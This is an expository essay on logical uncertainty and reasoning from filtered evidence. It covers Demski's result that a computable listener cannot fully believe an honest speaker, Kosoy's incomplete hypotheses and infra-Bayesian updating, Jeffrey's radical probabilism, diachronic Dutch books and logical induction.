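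Demski still regarded logical induction, which also resists trolls but isn't strictly Bayesian, as the gold standard for logical uncertainty. He hoped that further work on simple sampling processes would recover more of logical induction's good properties. *Embedded Agency* (2019) is less enthusiastic about the general approach. It finds that a Bayesian prior updated on proofs captures mathematical intuition poorly without a restricted domain and a carefully designed prior.

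### Sampling programs instead of sentences

Drawing programs at random might let the reasoner learn patterns, since a program can express a rule that covers infinitely many sentences. Researchers had already tried this with Demski's original scheme, using programs that print lists of sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* gives a reason to think that such a prior can't even learn that a coin lands heads 30% of the time. A program that predicts each of the first 1,000 flips has probably gotten at least one wrong, and the programs that got every flip right have a share of roughly 1 in 2⁸⁸¹ of the weight. A program that makes no predictions until flip 1,001 only has to specify that number, which might take twenty bits. Such programs therefore have far more weight than those that predicted every flip correctly, but their predictions don't draw on the earlier flips. The argument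 is a proof sketch, with an acknowledged gap concerning programs that predict only some of the flips.

Printed lists cause another problem. A program may take arbitrarily long to print x, so there is no known time by which x will probably be settled, and the prior is no longer computable. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, replaced programs that print sentences with programs that judge them. Each takes a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. Eisenstat's requirement of propositional consistency then becomes one such judge among many, and the process draws others as it goes along:

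1. Draw a program at random, and add it to the pool if it accepts the whole history of sentences so far.
2. Draw a sentence s, and ask every program in the pool whether s or not-s could come next. Permanently discard any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
3. Compare the total weight of the programs that accept only s with that of the programs that accept only not-s. Choose s or not-s at random in proportion to these weights, and discard the programs on the losing side.
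4. Repeat.

If the true sentences obey some rule that a program can check in time, that program never makes a mistake and keeps its weight. A program that conflicts with the true sentences drops out at its first mistake. The total weight of all programs that will ever make a mistake is finite, and each can make only one, so the weight of those making a mistake at any given step shrinks towards zero. Appel concluded that the true rules would eventually prevail. For example, the reasoner could come to trust another machine by learning a rule that rejects any list containing both "the machine printed s" and not-s. The earlier program-sampling prior could give positive probability to the machine's whole infinite output, but this reasoner would not need to.

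Appel presented most of the prior's advantages under the heading "handwaving". These included the claims that the probabilities are computable, that the reasoner can condition on announced sentences, and that it will learn every rule that can be checked within the time limit. Appel also claimed there that a test that takes much less computation could replace full propositional consistency, which would let the reasoner be uncertain about logical puzzles too large for a truth table.

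A problem with that last claim soon emerged. The quick test rejects a list only when it contains a sentence, some premises, and an implication from those premises to the sentence's negation. A list with a, "if a then s" and "if a then not-s" can pass this test until s comes up, when the test rejects both s and not-s. The process then discards the test permanently, so the reasoner would come to expect that even a useful rule of logic will one day stop applying. Appel suggested letting the process halt in such cases and rescaling the remaining probabilities. He said they would still be computable, but postponed the proof.

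The prior also oddly leads the reasoner to expect later sentences to obey more rules than earlier ones, because the pool keeps growing. Appel also found it hard to combine the near-certainty that x or not-x will soon appear with the belief that neither will appear for an astronomically long time. The coin may be a problem too, because a program can accept everything until flip 1,001 and only then reject one outcome.

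Appel did not show that the new prior resists trolls. Eisenstat's floor depends on x always joining the sequence if drawn, unless it contradicts earlier sentences. Here the programs can vote x down because of a pattern in those sentences, including one that a troll put there, so the argument for the floor no longer applies. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski took up the question of whether any computable prior could learn such patterns and still believe an honest source.

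## Why a computable reasoner cannot fully believe an honest speaker

A listener who conditions on claims-X needs beliefs about what the speaker will state and beliefs about the world the statements describe. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argued that four modest-looking conditions on these beliefs cannot all hold. The speaker in the argument never lies and needs no motive for choosing one truth over another. The listener may even predict every statement correctly.

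### Four conditions

At each time step, the listener hears either one statement or silence. The notation claimsₜ-X stands for the event that the speaker states X at time t. Demski's conditions are as follows.

1. The listener has a rich hypothesis space: for any computably enumerable set of statements, it gives some positive probability to the speaker listing exactly that set.
2. The listener believes that the speaker is honest: P(X | claimsₜ-X) = 1 whenever claimsₜ-X has positive probability.
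3. The listener's beliefs are minimally consistent: P(X) + P(¬X) ≤ 1 for every X, whatever it has heard so far.
4. The listener's beliefs are computable.

Condition 1 is a reasonable demand on a listener with limited time, because it concerns only what the speaker eventually states, however slowly. Suppose the listener considers only speakers whose next statement is quick to predict. For any given program, one of these speakers can list its output by running the program a step at a time and staying silent, or repeating something trivial like "1 = 1", until the program prints something. The listener can consider one such speaker for each program, giving less weight to longer programs, and can then calculate the probability of the next statement to any accuracy. Demski's condition doesn't require the listener to consider a speaker who knows which programs halt, or one who thinks slightly faster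 than the listener does.

Condition 1 is too strong as stated, though, because some computably enumerable sets contain both a statement and its negation. A listener that heard both from a speaker it considered honest would have to give each a probability of 1, which violates condition 3 whether or not the listener's beliefs are computable. So condition 1 should cover only sets that never contain both a statement and its negation. The imagined speakers can meet this restriction by staying silent whenever their program prints the negation of something they have already stated. The theorems of PA still qualify, since PA is consistent.

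After this repair, any three of the conditions can hold without the fourth:

- A listener that gives every statement a probability of 0.5, whatever the speaker states, does not believe the speaker.
- A listener that gives every statement a probability of 1 is not minimally consistent.
- Eisenstat's reasoner meets conditions 2, 3 and 4, but it has no rich hypothesis space because it assumes that announcements are random draws.
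- A listener with unlimited computing power can set P(X) equal to the probability that the speaker will ever state X. No speaker it considers would state both X and ¬X, so the two probabilities never add up to more than 1.

### A speaker who recites arithmetic

To show that the four conditions cannot all hold, let H be the hypothesis that the speaker will list exactly the theorems of PA. By condition 1, H has positive probability. Suppose some finite history h, a list of everything the speaker has stated so far, would raise the probability of H to 0.7.

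1. If X is a theorem, H implies that the speaker will state X sooner or later. After h, the probability that the speaker states X at some time is therefore at least 0.7.
2. The listener is certain that whatever the speaker states is true, so P(X | h) is also at least 0.7.
3. If X is an anti-theorem, then ¬X is a theorem, so P(¬X | h) is at least 0.7. By minimal consistency, P(X | h) is at most 0.3.
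4. Computable probabilities cannot separate the theorems from the anti-theorems in this way, so the listener's beliefs are not computable.

The argument works with any probability above one half in place of 0.7. It doesn't require knowing which history h is, because h is a finite list, so if it exists, there is also an algorithm with h written into it. No actual speaker is needed either, because the listener's prior already determines what it would believe after hearing h.

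A reasoner that respects "and", "or" and "not" runs into a contradiction even without any history. Since it considers the speaker honest, it must give "the first n theorems are all true" a probability of at least P(H), however large n is. But if its beliefs are computable and propositionally coherent, this probability goes to zero as n grows, as in the argument about the predictable troll. Demski's version assumes much less, since a minimally consistent listener may still give "X and Y" a higher probability than X.

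### Why confidence in the hypothesis can pass one half

The proof requires that h exists. In the proof sketch, Demski argues that it does because H makes distinctive predictions, so enough successes could raise H's probability above one half. This argument needs more detail, because a hypothesis can predict perfectly forever without becoming more probable relative to a rival that predicts equally well.

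Suppose first that the listener considers only speakers who follow a deterministic program. There are countably many such programs, so if H has positive probability, at least one program that lists the theorems of PA does too. Suppose its probability is 0.001. The other programs share the remaining 0.999, and a finite group of them accounts for all but 0.0005 of that. Each program in this group either makes the same statements as the first program forever or departs from it at some step. A program that never departs also lists exactly the theorems of PA, so its probability counts towards H. If the speaker's statements still match the first program's after the last departure, the listener has ruled out every program in the group that would make H false. The remaining programs that would make H false had a total initial probability of at most 0.0005, while those that make H true had at least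 0.001, so H now has a probability of at least two-thirds.

The listener may also consider speakers who choose their statements partly at random. The full sequence of statements would still settle whether H is true, so Lévy's zero-one law, the special case of the Upward Theorem for yes-or-no questions, applies. By this law, the listener's probability for H converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of sequences to which the listener gives probability zero. Since H has positive probability, some sequence exists for which H is true and its probability goes to 1. That probability passes 0.7, or any other number below 1, after finitely many statements.

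The Upward Theorem did not protect the reasoner from the troll, because a computable reasoner gives probability zero to the consistent completions of PA. Here the rich hypothesis space gives positive probability to the speaker reciting the theorems, so the guarantee applies. The listener can learn that the speaker is doing this, which makes the listener's beliefs about arithmetic uncomputable.

### Predictable statements and uncomputable beliefs

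The result is surprising because the listener's task looks easy. Once the listener is fairly sure which program the speaker is running, it can run that program to predict the next statement or, given enough time, the millionth.

The difficulty comes from the statements taken together. Suppose the listener gives H a probability of 0.7 and wants a probability for some sentence X. It runs the program for a million steps, and neither X nor ¬X appears. If X will appear later, whether at step 1,000,001 or step 10¹⁰⁰, then P(X) must be at least 0.7. If ¬X will appear instead, P(X) can be at most 0.3. The listener can wait to see which appears, but PA may leave X undecided, so the wait may never end, and the listener cannot in general compute when to give up.

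In the discussion of Demski's post, a reader asked why the listener couldn't be mistaken about what PA proves. If T is a theorem that the speaker has not yet stated, the listener might give "the speaker will state T" a probability of 0.01 and "the speaker will state not-T" a probability of 0.99. Demski replied that the listener believes a hypothesis about the speaker, that the speaker is running a certain program. If that program prints T at step n, then under the hypothesis the speaker states T at step n with probability 1, however large n is. A listener that gives this hypothesis a probability above one half cannot give its consequence a probability of 0.01, even if the listener has never heard of PA.

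Demski argues that, under the Bayesian notion of belief, the listener cannot accept the hypothesis and work out this consequence later. A conditional probability of 1 is 1 from the start, however long it would take to calculate. The same assumption of logical omniscience causes trouble for priors over mathematics, but here the problem arises from an ordinary hypothesis about what somebody will say next.

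### Less than perfect trust

The problem remains even if the listener gives X a probability below 1 after hearing the speaker state it. A cautious listener would do this, because few real speakers are perfectly honest and the listener might mishear even one who is. Suppose the listener gives any statement a probability of at least 0.6 after hearing it, whatever the speaker has said before. By the argument above, some history makes the listener 90% sure that the speaker is running one particular program that lists the theorems of PA. Every theorem then has a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and every anti-theorem at most 0.46. Computing these probabilities would still separate the theorems from the anti-theorems.

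The same impossibility therefore applies to a listener whose trust always exceeds one half by some fixed amount. The listener can escape it only if there are some statements it would consider no more likely to be true than false, even after hearing the speaker make them.

The listener might instead be unsure whether the speaker is honest, where honesty means that everything the speaker will ever state is true. Demski considers the listener's beliefs conditional on honesty. If the listener's hypotheses are just as rich once it supposes that the speaker is honest, these conditional beliefs meet the first three conditions, so they can't be computable. This holds for any positive probability the listener gives to honesty, however small. A computable listener therefore cannot treat perfect honesty as one possibility among others and work out what would follow from it.

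The proof uses only one fact from arithmetic, which is that no algorithm can separate the statements the speaker will eventually make from their negations. The speaker therefore does not have to recite theorems. It could instead make statements such as "This machine will halt and accept" about actual computers with as much memory as they need. But the proof does require that the speaker might go on forever. If the listener were sure that the speaker would stop after a million statements, it could calculate everything it needed.

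### Whether filtering is to blame

The reader who asked about T also doubted that the result had much to do with filtered evidence. This reader thought that it would be wrong, whether or not the process printed truths, to assume that the listener can reason now about everything an endless process will ever print.

If the reasoner gives H a probability of 0.7, its probability that the speaker will ever state X must be at least 0.7 if X is a theorem of PA and at most 0.3 if it isn't. A reasoner that could compute this probability for every X could therefore decide which sentences PA proves, which no algorithm can do. The argument doesn't assume honesty or consistency.

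But a listener can predict each statement as it comes without assigning a probability to "the speaker will ever state X". A listener who believes the speaker is honest loses this option, because it must give X at least as high a probability as "the speaker will ever state X". X may be an ordinary claim that the listener has to act on today. The uncomputability therefore comes from the endless sequence of statements, and belief in the speaker's honesty spreads it to the listener's other beliefs.

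The standard rule for filtered evidence also contributes to this problem, because it requires the listener to have probabilities for what the speaker will state. A listener that conditions on X alone doesn't need those probabilities, so conditions 1 and 2 do not arise, and its beliefs can be computable. However, the clever arguer deceives this listener, and the troll manipulates its beliefs.

Demski largely accepted the reader's framing. He had written about filtered evidence because he came upon the argument while confused about that topic, and he thought the result caused trouble for the usual Bayesian treatment. For people who already knew the research on logical uncertainty, he said, it would be better to present the result as a negative one about modifying Eisenstat's prior so that it learns richer patterns. But he did not agree that the lesson was just that the listener can't have a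 perfect model of the speaker. Each of his conditions, taken separately, allows the listener's hypotheses to include a perfect model of the speaker.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning, offered a different explanation in the same discussion. Believing that a speaker is honest implicitly means believing that anything the speaker states, at any future time, will be true. Kosoy was not surprised that such a belief leads to computational problems.

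In Kosoy's example, Bob asks Alice yes-or-no questions, and Alice earns +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Carol tells Alice a question together with its answer. Alice starts out knowing little about Bob or Carol and learns as she goes. For Alice, Carol's honesty means that if Carol will ever give the answer Y to question X, and Bob asks X, then the correct answer is Y.

To use this rule when Bob asks something Carol hasn't covered yet, Alice would have to search everything Carol will ever say for the answer. If Carol is working through the theorems of PA, the search might never end. Alice can't have this rule among her hypotheses, so she can't learn it. But she could have a weaker rule with a time limit: if Bob asks X at time t, and Carol gives the answer Y by time t + 1,000, then the correct answer is Y.

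The weaker rule still doesn't fit an ordinary Bayesian prior, because a Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything Alice will observe. That includes which questions Bob will ask, and Bob may be far too complicated for her to simulate. Kosoy's solution is an *incomplete hypothesis*, which predicts only some features of the world. Alice can use one that combines time-limited honesty with a full simulation of Carol and makes no predictions about Bob's questions. Once she has learned it, she can correctly answer every question that Carol has already answered or will answer within the next 1,000 steps.

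Kosoy then changed the example so that Bob and Carol have the same role. Each asks a question, waits for Alice's answer and then reveals the correct one. Perfect honesty now causes no difficulty, because it means that the same question always has the same answer, and Alice can apply this rule by remembering what she has heard. She can also learn a second incomplete hypothesis that simulates Carol as the conversation proceeds, which lets Alice answer each question when Carol asks it.

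Suppose Bob asks at step 50 whether X is true, and Carol will not ask until step one billion. Together, the two hypotheses imply the correct answer at step 50, because Carol's answer will be right and must match Bob's. But Alice can find that answer only by running her simulation of Carol until X comes up, and she doesn't know how long that will take or whether it will ever happen. If Carol eventually asks about every theorem and anti-theorem of PA, a reasoner who acted on everything the two hypotheses jointly imply could separate the theorems from the anti-theorems, which no computable reasoner can do. Alice can therefore learn both hypotheses and use each where it applies, but she cannot learn their conjunction.

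This fits badly with the usual idea that someone who believes A and believes B should also believe "A and B". Kosoy suggested a behavioural reading, on which believing something means acting as well as possible given that it is true. In this sense, Alice can believe that Carol is honest or believe an exact account of what Carol does, but not both at once. The reader who had questioned Demski's framing was still puzzled, because an exact account of Carol seemed to include everything she would ever say. Her future statements do follow from that account, but Alice can predict Carol perfectly at every step without ever having worked out everything that follows from it.

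### How an agent can learn an incomplete hypothesis

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) had already defined these hypotheses mathematically. An incomplete model is a *convex* set of probability distributions over everything an agent might observe, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. An ordinary hypothesis is a set with one member. Kosoy's main example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before. The model contains every distribution that obeys this rule, however the other bits behave. Another model describes a sensor that has three possible readings and gives one of them uniformly at random 30% of the time, so the model requires only that each reading always has a probability of at least 0.1.

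Kosoy proved that, for any countable collection of such models that meets some technical conditions, there is a way of forecasting that, with probability one, comes closer and closer to obeying every model the world satisfies. The parts of the world that a model leaves open can be arbitrarily complex, and an opponent can even choose them after seeing the forecasts. The proof treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market, an idea Kosoy adapted from logical induction. It shows that good prices exist but does not establish how long they would take to compute.

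A Bayesian mixture of complete hypotheses can fail here. Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that, roughly, averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, recounts a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that this predictor can fail to learn the repeated-bit rule. They chose the free bits based on the predictor's own forecasts. Although the rule always held, the predictor infinitely often gave the correct repeated bit a probability below some fixed level less than 1. A rescaled version of the predictor, whose probabilities for the next bit always add up to 1, does learn all such rules.

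Kusum showed that another version also learns them. It uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a machine is to print a 1, even when that machine uses the same device. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. With the oracle, further hypotheses can use the predictor's own forecasts.

Suppose a partial rule sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1. The repeated-bit rule sets both limits to 0 or both to 1 at every second step, and allows anything from 0 to 1 at the others. Kusum's proof has three steps:

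1. Construct a new hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecast whenever it is within the limits, and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit.
2. This hypothesis is one of those the predictor averages over, because the oracle allows hypotheses that refer to the predictor's own forecasts. It therefore starts with some positive weight, which is larger if the rule has a short description.
3. Whenever the predictor strays outside the limits, the new hypothesis can be expected to predict better. But no hypothesis can outperform the average by more than its starting weight allows, so the predictor can't keep straying.

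The proof also bounds how far the predictor's forecasts are likely to fall outside the limits in total. Suppose the length of the rule's description, plus a constant that is the same for every rule, is 100 bits. Then, on average, fewer than 3,500 forecasts in an infinite sequence miss the limits by more than 0.1.

This suggests why the time limit matters for Alice. Kusum's theorem applies to rules for which an algorithm can, after any history, either produce a prediction or determine that the rule makes none. The rule "Give the answer that Carol has given, or will give within 1,000 steps" qualifies if Alice can simulate Carol. Without the time limit, it would not qualify, because Alice's search for Carol's answer might never end, and she would not know whether the rule makes a prediction.

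But Kusum's predictor isn't computable. At best, an algorithm can approach a reflective oracle's answers, but its output never shows how close it is. So the theorem shows only that an idealised reasoner, one close to a Bayesian mixture, can learn partial rules, and Demski's fourth condition doesn't apply to that reasoner.

### Acting on an incomplete hypothesis

An incomplete hypothesis doesn't give a probability to everything, so an agent that uses one can't always calculate an average payoff. In *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory Kosoy and Appel set out in 2020, the agent considers every distribution the hypothesis allows and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Uncertainty to which an agent can't reasonably attach probabilities is called *Knightian*, after the economist Frank Knight. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal,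 Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as separating Knightian uncertainty from the ordinary kind, which the agent can average over.

The obvious way to update, conditioning each distribution in the set separately and then looking at the worst case, can go wrong. One example is a Monty Hall contestant who has no idea what the filter is. As before, the contestant picks door 1, and the filter is described by q, the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. The contestant also has $1 and, after the host opens a door, can spend it on a ticket that pays $6 if the car is behind door 1.

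Before the host opens a door, door 1 has a probability of 1/3 whatever q is, so a plan to buy the ticket either way is worth $2 on average, against $1 for keeping the money. If the host then opens door 3, door 1's probability becomes q/(1 + q), which could be as low as 0. The contestant refuses the ticket because it could be worthless. The same happens if the host opens door 2, since the ticket could be worthless at q = 1. The contestant therefore refuses the ticket whichever door the host opens, despite knowing beforehand that buying was better on average for every possible host.

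The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by attaching an extra number, called an *offset*, to each distribution in the set. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent stops considering them but adds to the offset what they contributed to its plan's expected payoff. In the example, if the contestant planned to buy the ticket either way, the offset after door 3 opens is 2 − 2q, which is $6 times the chance that the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 2.

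| Host's q | Buy, by plain conditioning | Refuse, by plain conditioning | Buy, with the offset | Refuse, with the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1 | $2 | $2.33 |
| 1/2 | $2 | $1 | $2 | $1.50 |
| 1 | $3 | $1 | $2 | $0.67 |
| **Worst case** | **$0** | **$1** | **$2** | **$0.67** |

With the offset, buying has the better worst case, so the contestant keeps to the plan. The full update also rescales the values, which does not change their order. When the set contains a single distribution, the offset is the same for every choice, and the method reduces to Bayes's rule. The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice now depends on events it knows did not happen, as in updateless decision theory.

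Most work on infra-Bayesianism has been theoretical. Much of it concerns *regret*, the difference between what an agent earns while learning and what the best policy would have earned. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, such as slot machines, when each option has a set of possible distributions over its results. It proves upper limits on regret in many natural cases, but leaves open when an efficient algorithm can achieve them and how to extend the theory to problems where the agent's choices affect its later situation. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues this theoretical work.

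Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It stores only the extreme points of its set of distributions, much as a polygon can be described by its corners. In a choice among uncertain options, it had lower worst-case regret than conventional learning agents. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one containing a thousand. The agent learned to take only the closed box. Both tests are much simpler than Alice's task, because each round starts afresh and has only a few possible outcomes, while Alice has to learn rules about an endless series of statements and simulate one of the people making them.

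### A reasoner that cannot suspect perfect honesty

Demski liked Kosoy's example. The idea that Carol's answers are correct seemed very simple to him, but a Bayesian with limited computing power can't represent it. He compared this to the problem of modelling someone who relies on resources outside their own mind, such as a calculator or a notepad. He was impressed by how much Kosoy could do with incomplete hypotheses.

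Demski's main reservation about the solution was that Alice has no hypothesis that Carol is always honest. An outside observer can see that Alice is approximating honesty as well as her computing power allows, but Alice herself only has hypotheses such as that Carol is reliable up to 1,000 steps ahead, or perhaps 2,000. Demski found this philosophically unsatisfying, and possibly worrying for people trying to align AI systems with human intentions. He would have preferred an agent that could suspect perfect honesty and reason about it using manageable approximations, though he acknowledged that this might be too much to ask.

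He suggested testing Alice on honesty itself. Whenever she got one of Bob's questions wrong, she might have to bet on what Carol would say if Carol ever addressed that question. The bet is called off if Carol never addresses it, so Alice doesn't have to work out whether Carol will.

Demski also pointed out that weakening honesty is a radical departure from the standard treatment of filtered evidence, which assumes that observing X implies X. The change affects how Alice's beliefs move over time. Suppose Carol is working through the theorems of PA, Alice simulates her perfectly, and Carol will state X at step 5,000. Alice looks 1,000 steps ahead, so at step 3,999 she cannot yet see X and might give it a probability of 0.5. At step 4,000 she can see it, and the probability rises to 1. Alice had predicted exactly what Carol would say at step 4,000, so conditioning on that statement could not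 have changed her beliefs. Her belief in X changed because she had calculated one step further.

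## Giving up the rule that every update is a conditioning

Alice's change of mind about X breaks the standard rule that a rational agent changes its beliefs only by conditioning on a new observation. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey began to question that rule in the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to the limits of computation. His position, which he called *radical probabilism*, was that an agent's beliefs at any one time should obey the laws of probability, but can rationally change without conditioning on a certainty. Logical induction, designed decades later for reasoning about mathematics, takes a similar approach and provides an algorithm for it.

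### What Bayes's rule assumes

The rule that every change of belief should be a Bayesian update follows from five assumptions:

1. An agent has different beliefs at different times.
2. At each time, its beliefs obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations give it a reason to change them.
4. After observing E, it gives E a probability of 1.
5. Observing E leaves its probabilities conditional on E as they were. This condition is called *rigidity*.

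Once E has probability 1, the new probability of any hypothesis H equals the new P(H | E). By rigidity, this equals the old P(H | E), so the update follows Bayes's rule. The third assumption rules out every other kind of change.

Jeffrey kept the first two assumptions and rejected the other three as general requirements. Someone who glimpses a cloth in poor light may become 80% sure that it is red. Jeffrey doubted that this person has become certain of any statement that explains the 80%, partly because he saw no sharp boundary between sensing and believing. Rigidity can fail when people need time to work out what they have learned. A mathematician who sees a convincing proof of a surprising result may not know in advance what else to revise. Someone who thinks about a problem for an hour may also rationally change their mind without observing anything.

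### Becoming 80% sure

Jeffrey's best-known rule gives up certainty but keeps rigidity. If experience moves the probability of A to c, the new probability of any other statement B is

P_new(B) = c × P(B | A) + (1 − c) × P(B | not-A)

Suppose a shopkeeper thinks a piece of cloth is equally likely to be red or not. She expects to sell it this week with probability 0.9 if it is red and 0.4 if it isn't, so her probability of a sale is 0.65. She then glimpses the cloth and becomes 80% sure that it is red. Under Jeffrey's rule, her probability of a sale becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.80. If the glimpse had made her certain that the cloth was red, the rule would have reduced to Bayes's rule. Jeffrey considered his rule a permissible way to change one's mind, not a requirement of rationality.

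Awkwardly, the rule can give different results depending on the order of two experiences. A farmer thinks the probability that it rained is 0.5 both for her field and for the next village, and she is 80% sure that both had the same weather. A damp-looking road raises her probability for the village to 0.6, which raises the field's to 0.56. Dark patches of soil then raise the field's to 0.6, which raises the village's to 0.62. If she notices the soil first, the field ends at 0.62 and the village at 0.60. In either order, the second experience counts for less because the first has already moved the probability most of the way to 0.6.

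*Virtual evidence*, a method associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, avoids this by recording how strongly an experience favours a statement rather than what the statement's final probability should be. The farmer treats each clue as a likelihood ratio of 3:2 in favour of rain and multiplies her odds by it. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the field and the village both end at 0.66. The evidence is "virtual" because she needs no statement describing what she saw, and updates as if there were one with that likelihood ratio.

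This is convenient when the evidence is someone else's judgement. Suppose a buyer thinks a painting is equally likely to be genuine or forged. A chemist reports that the pigments favour it being genuine by 4:1, and a historian reports that the style favours forgery by 2:1. If the two judgements are independent, the odds that it is genuine become 2:1, and the buyer doesn't need to understand either test.

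Virtual evidence also partly solves the problem of the unknown filter. Judy Benjamin couldn't list everything headquarters might have said, but with virtual evidence she needs only a ratio for the message she received. She still has to choose that ratio, and the right choice depends on the filter. For example, the clever arguer's four signs should get a ratio of about 0.44:1, but a buyer who ignores the arguer's silences will use 5:1. The buyer no longer needs a formal model of the arguer, but still needs to know how the arguer selects evidence.

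A Bayesian can reply that the chemist's report is itself an ordinary event, and that conditioning on "the chemist said 4:1" gives the same answer if the buyer's prior makes that report four times as likely for a genuine painting. But a Bayesian derives the ratio from probabilities already in the prior, while with virtual evidence it can come from any source. Almost any change of belief can therefore count as virtual evidence, because dividing each possibility's new probability by its old one gives the required ratios. The only exception is a change that raises a probability from zero. So the method hardly limits how an agent may change its mind, and any limits have to come from elsewhere.

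### A bookmaker who can foresee the update

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. A classic argument for the laws of probability is that an agent who violates them is open to a Dutch book. David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief, using bets made at different times.

Suppose an agent will soon learn whether E is true. It gives E a probability of 0.5, and H a probability of 0.8 given E. But if it learns E, it will give H a probability of only 0.6.

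1. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 80 cents. It pays $1 if H is true, and the bookmaker will refund the price if E is false.
2. The two also make an even bet of 10 cents, which the agent wins if E is true.
3. If E is false, the agent gets its 80 cents back and loses the 10-cent bet.
4. If E is true, the agent wins 10 cents. But it now values the ticket at 60 cents and is willing to sell it back at that price, which costs it 20 cents.

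The agent loses 10 cents either way. If it were going to raise its probability for H to 0.9, the bookmaker could profit by buying the ticket first and selling it back later.

The bookmaker therefore has to know in advance whether the agent will end up above or below 0.8. If the agent is equally likely to move to 0.6 or to 1, selling the ticket gains 20 cents in one case and loses 20 cents in the other. So Lewis's argument shows only that foreseeable updates should follow Bayes's rule, or Jeffrey's formula if experience leaves E uncertain. Updates that nobody can foresee may differ from the conditional probability, as long as they equal it on average.

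The argument also requires that the agent learn E whenever E is true, which can fail when evidence is filtered. A Monty Hall contestant doesn't always learn that there is a goat behind door 3 when there is one, because the host may open door 2 instead. Lewis's argument therefore supports conditioning on claims-X rather than on X.

Running an agent's algorithm reveals its future updates, but this takes time, and neither the agent nor a bookmaker with similar resources can always do it before the bets are due. A bookmaker with a much faster computer could exploit such an agent, but it could exploit any other agent of limited ability too. *Logical Induction* credits Ellery Eells with noticing in 1990 that a bookmaker can do this by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Since only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every bookmaker, a useful standard for limited reasoners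 has to limit the bookmakers as well.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Even if any single change of mind is permissible, changing one's mind endlessly can be harmful. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses about Yudkowsky's coin, that it lands heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, but the coin is fair. The odds between the two hypotheses depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up.

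With a fair coin, the lead of heads over tails wanders without limit in both directions and keeps returning to zero. Whenever either side leads by seven, the Bayesian is more than 99% sure that the coin favours that side, and this happens infinitely often for both sides. Its predictions are also wrong, because whenever it is confident it gives the next head a probability close to 2/3 or 1/3. An agent that stayed at even odds between the two wrong hypotheses would correctly give the next head a probability of 1/2.

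A bookmaker can profit from these swings. It buys a $1 ticket on "the coin favours heads" when the agent's price is below 10 cents, waits until the price is above 90 cents, and sells the ticket back. It gains more than 80 cents each time and can repeat this forever. It doesn't need to know that the coin is fair or when the next swing will come.

This isn't a Dutch book in the usual sense, because the profit isn't guaranteed. The bookmaker might buy a ticket whose price never recovers and lose up to 10 cents. The Bayesian is certain that the swings will end. The argument works only if a strategy with a small, limited risk and unlimited potential gains should count against the agent's beliefs.

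The Bayesian can also say that the mistake was to leave out the fair coin, which a prior over every possible bias would include. But suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times, and so on. An agent that assumes a fixed bias will forever swing between estimates near 5/6 and 1/6. The Bayesian can add this pattern to the prior as well, but it isn't clear whether a critic could always find another pattern that the new prior leaves out. The answer is clearer for arithmetic, because every computable, coherent prior gives probability zero to every consistent completion of PA, including the true one.

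In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski presents part of this dispute as a dialogue between an orthodox Bayesian and a sceptic. The Bayesian holds that conditioning is an ideal for unlimited minds, and that limited minds approach it by correcting their mistakes. The sceptic replies that how they correct them matters. For example, someone whose rule of thumb predicts slightly too many primes shouldn't fix the discrepancy by adding composite numbers to the list of primes. The sceptic wants standards for how a limited reasoner should revise its beliefs, and offers logical induction as the best available example.

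### Beliefs as share prices

*Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor refuted. It does so when discussing programs that cooperate with another program if they can prove that it will cooperate in return. A search for such a proof either succeeds within its budget or fails, so it gives no way to treat a statement as merely likely.

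In logical induction, the reasoner must buy or sell $1 shares in any sentence each day, at a price equal to the probability it assigns that sentence. A *deductive process* reveals sentences in batches. For example, by day n it might have revealed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A *trader* is a strategy that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. It is *efficient* if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. Its holdings have a value under each labelling of sentences as true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything revealed so far. The trader *exploits* the market if its total winnings, over all days and all such labellings, are bounded below but not above. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

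For instance, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the process reveals the sentence. From then on, each new share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents every day without adding to its possible losses.

Traders can also profit from sentences that PA leaves undecided. Suppose PA proves "x or y" but neither x nor y alone. A trader buys ten shares in x at 20 cents and ten in y at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process reveals "x or y", the shares must be worth at least $10 together, even though PA can't prove which ones pay.

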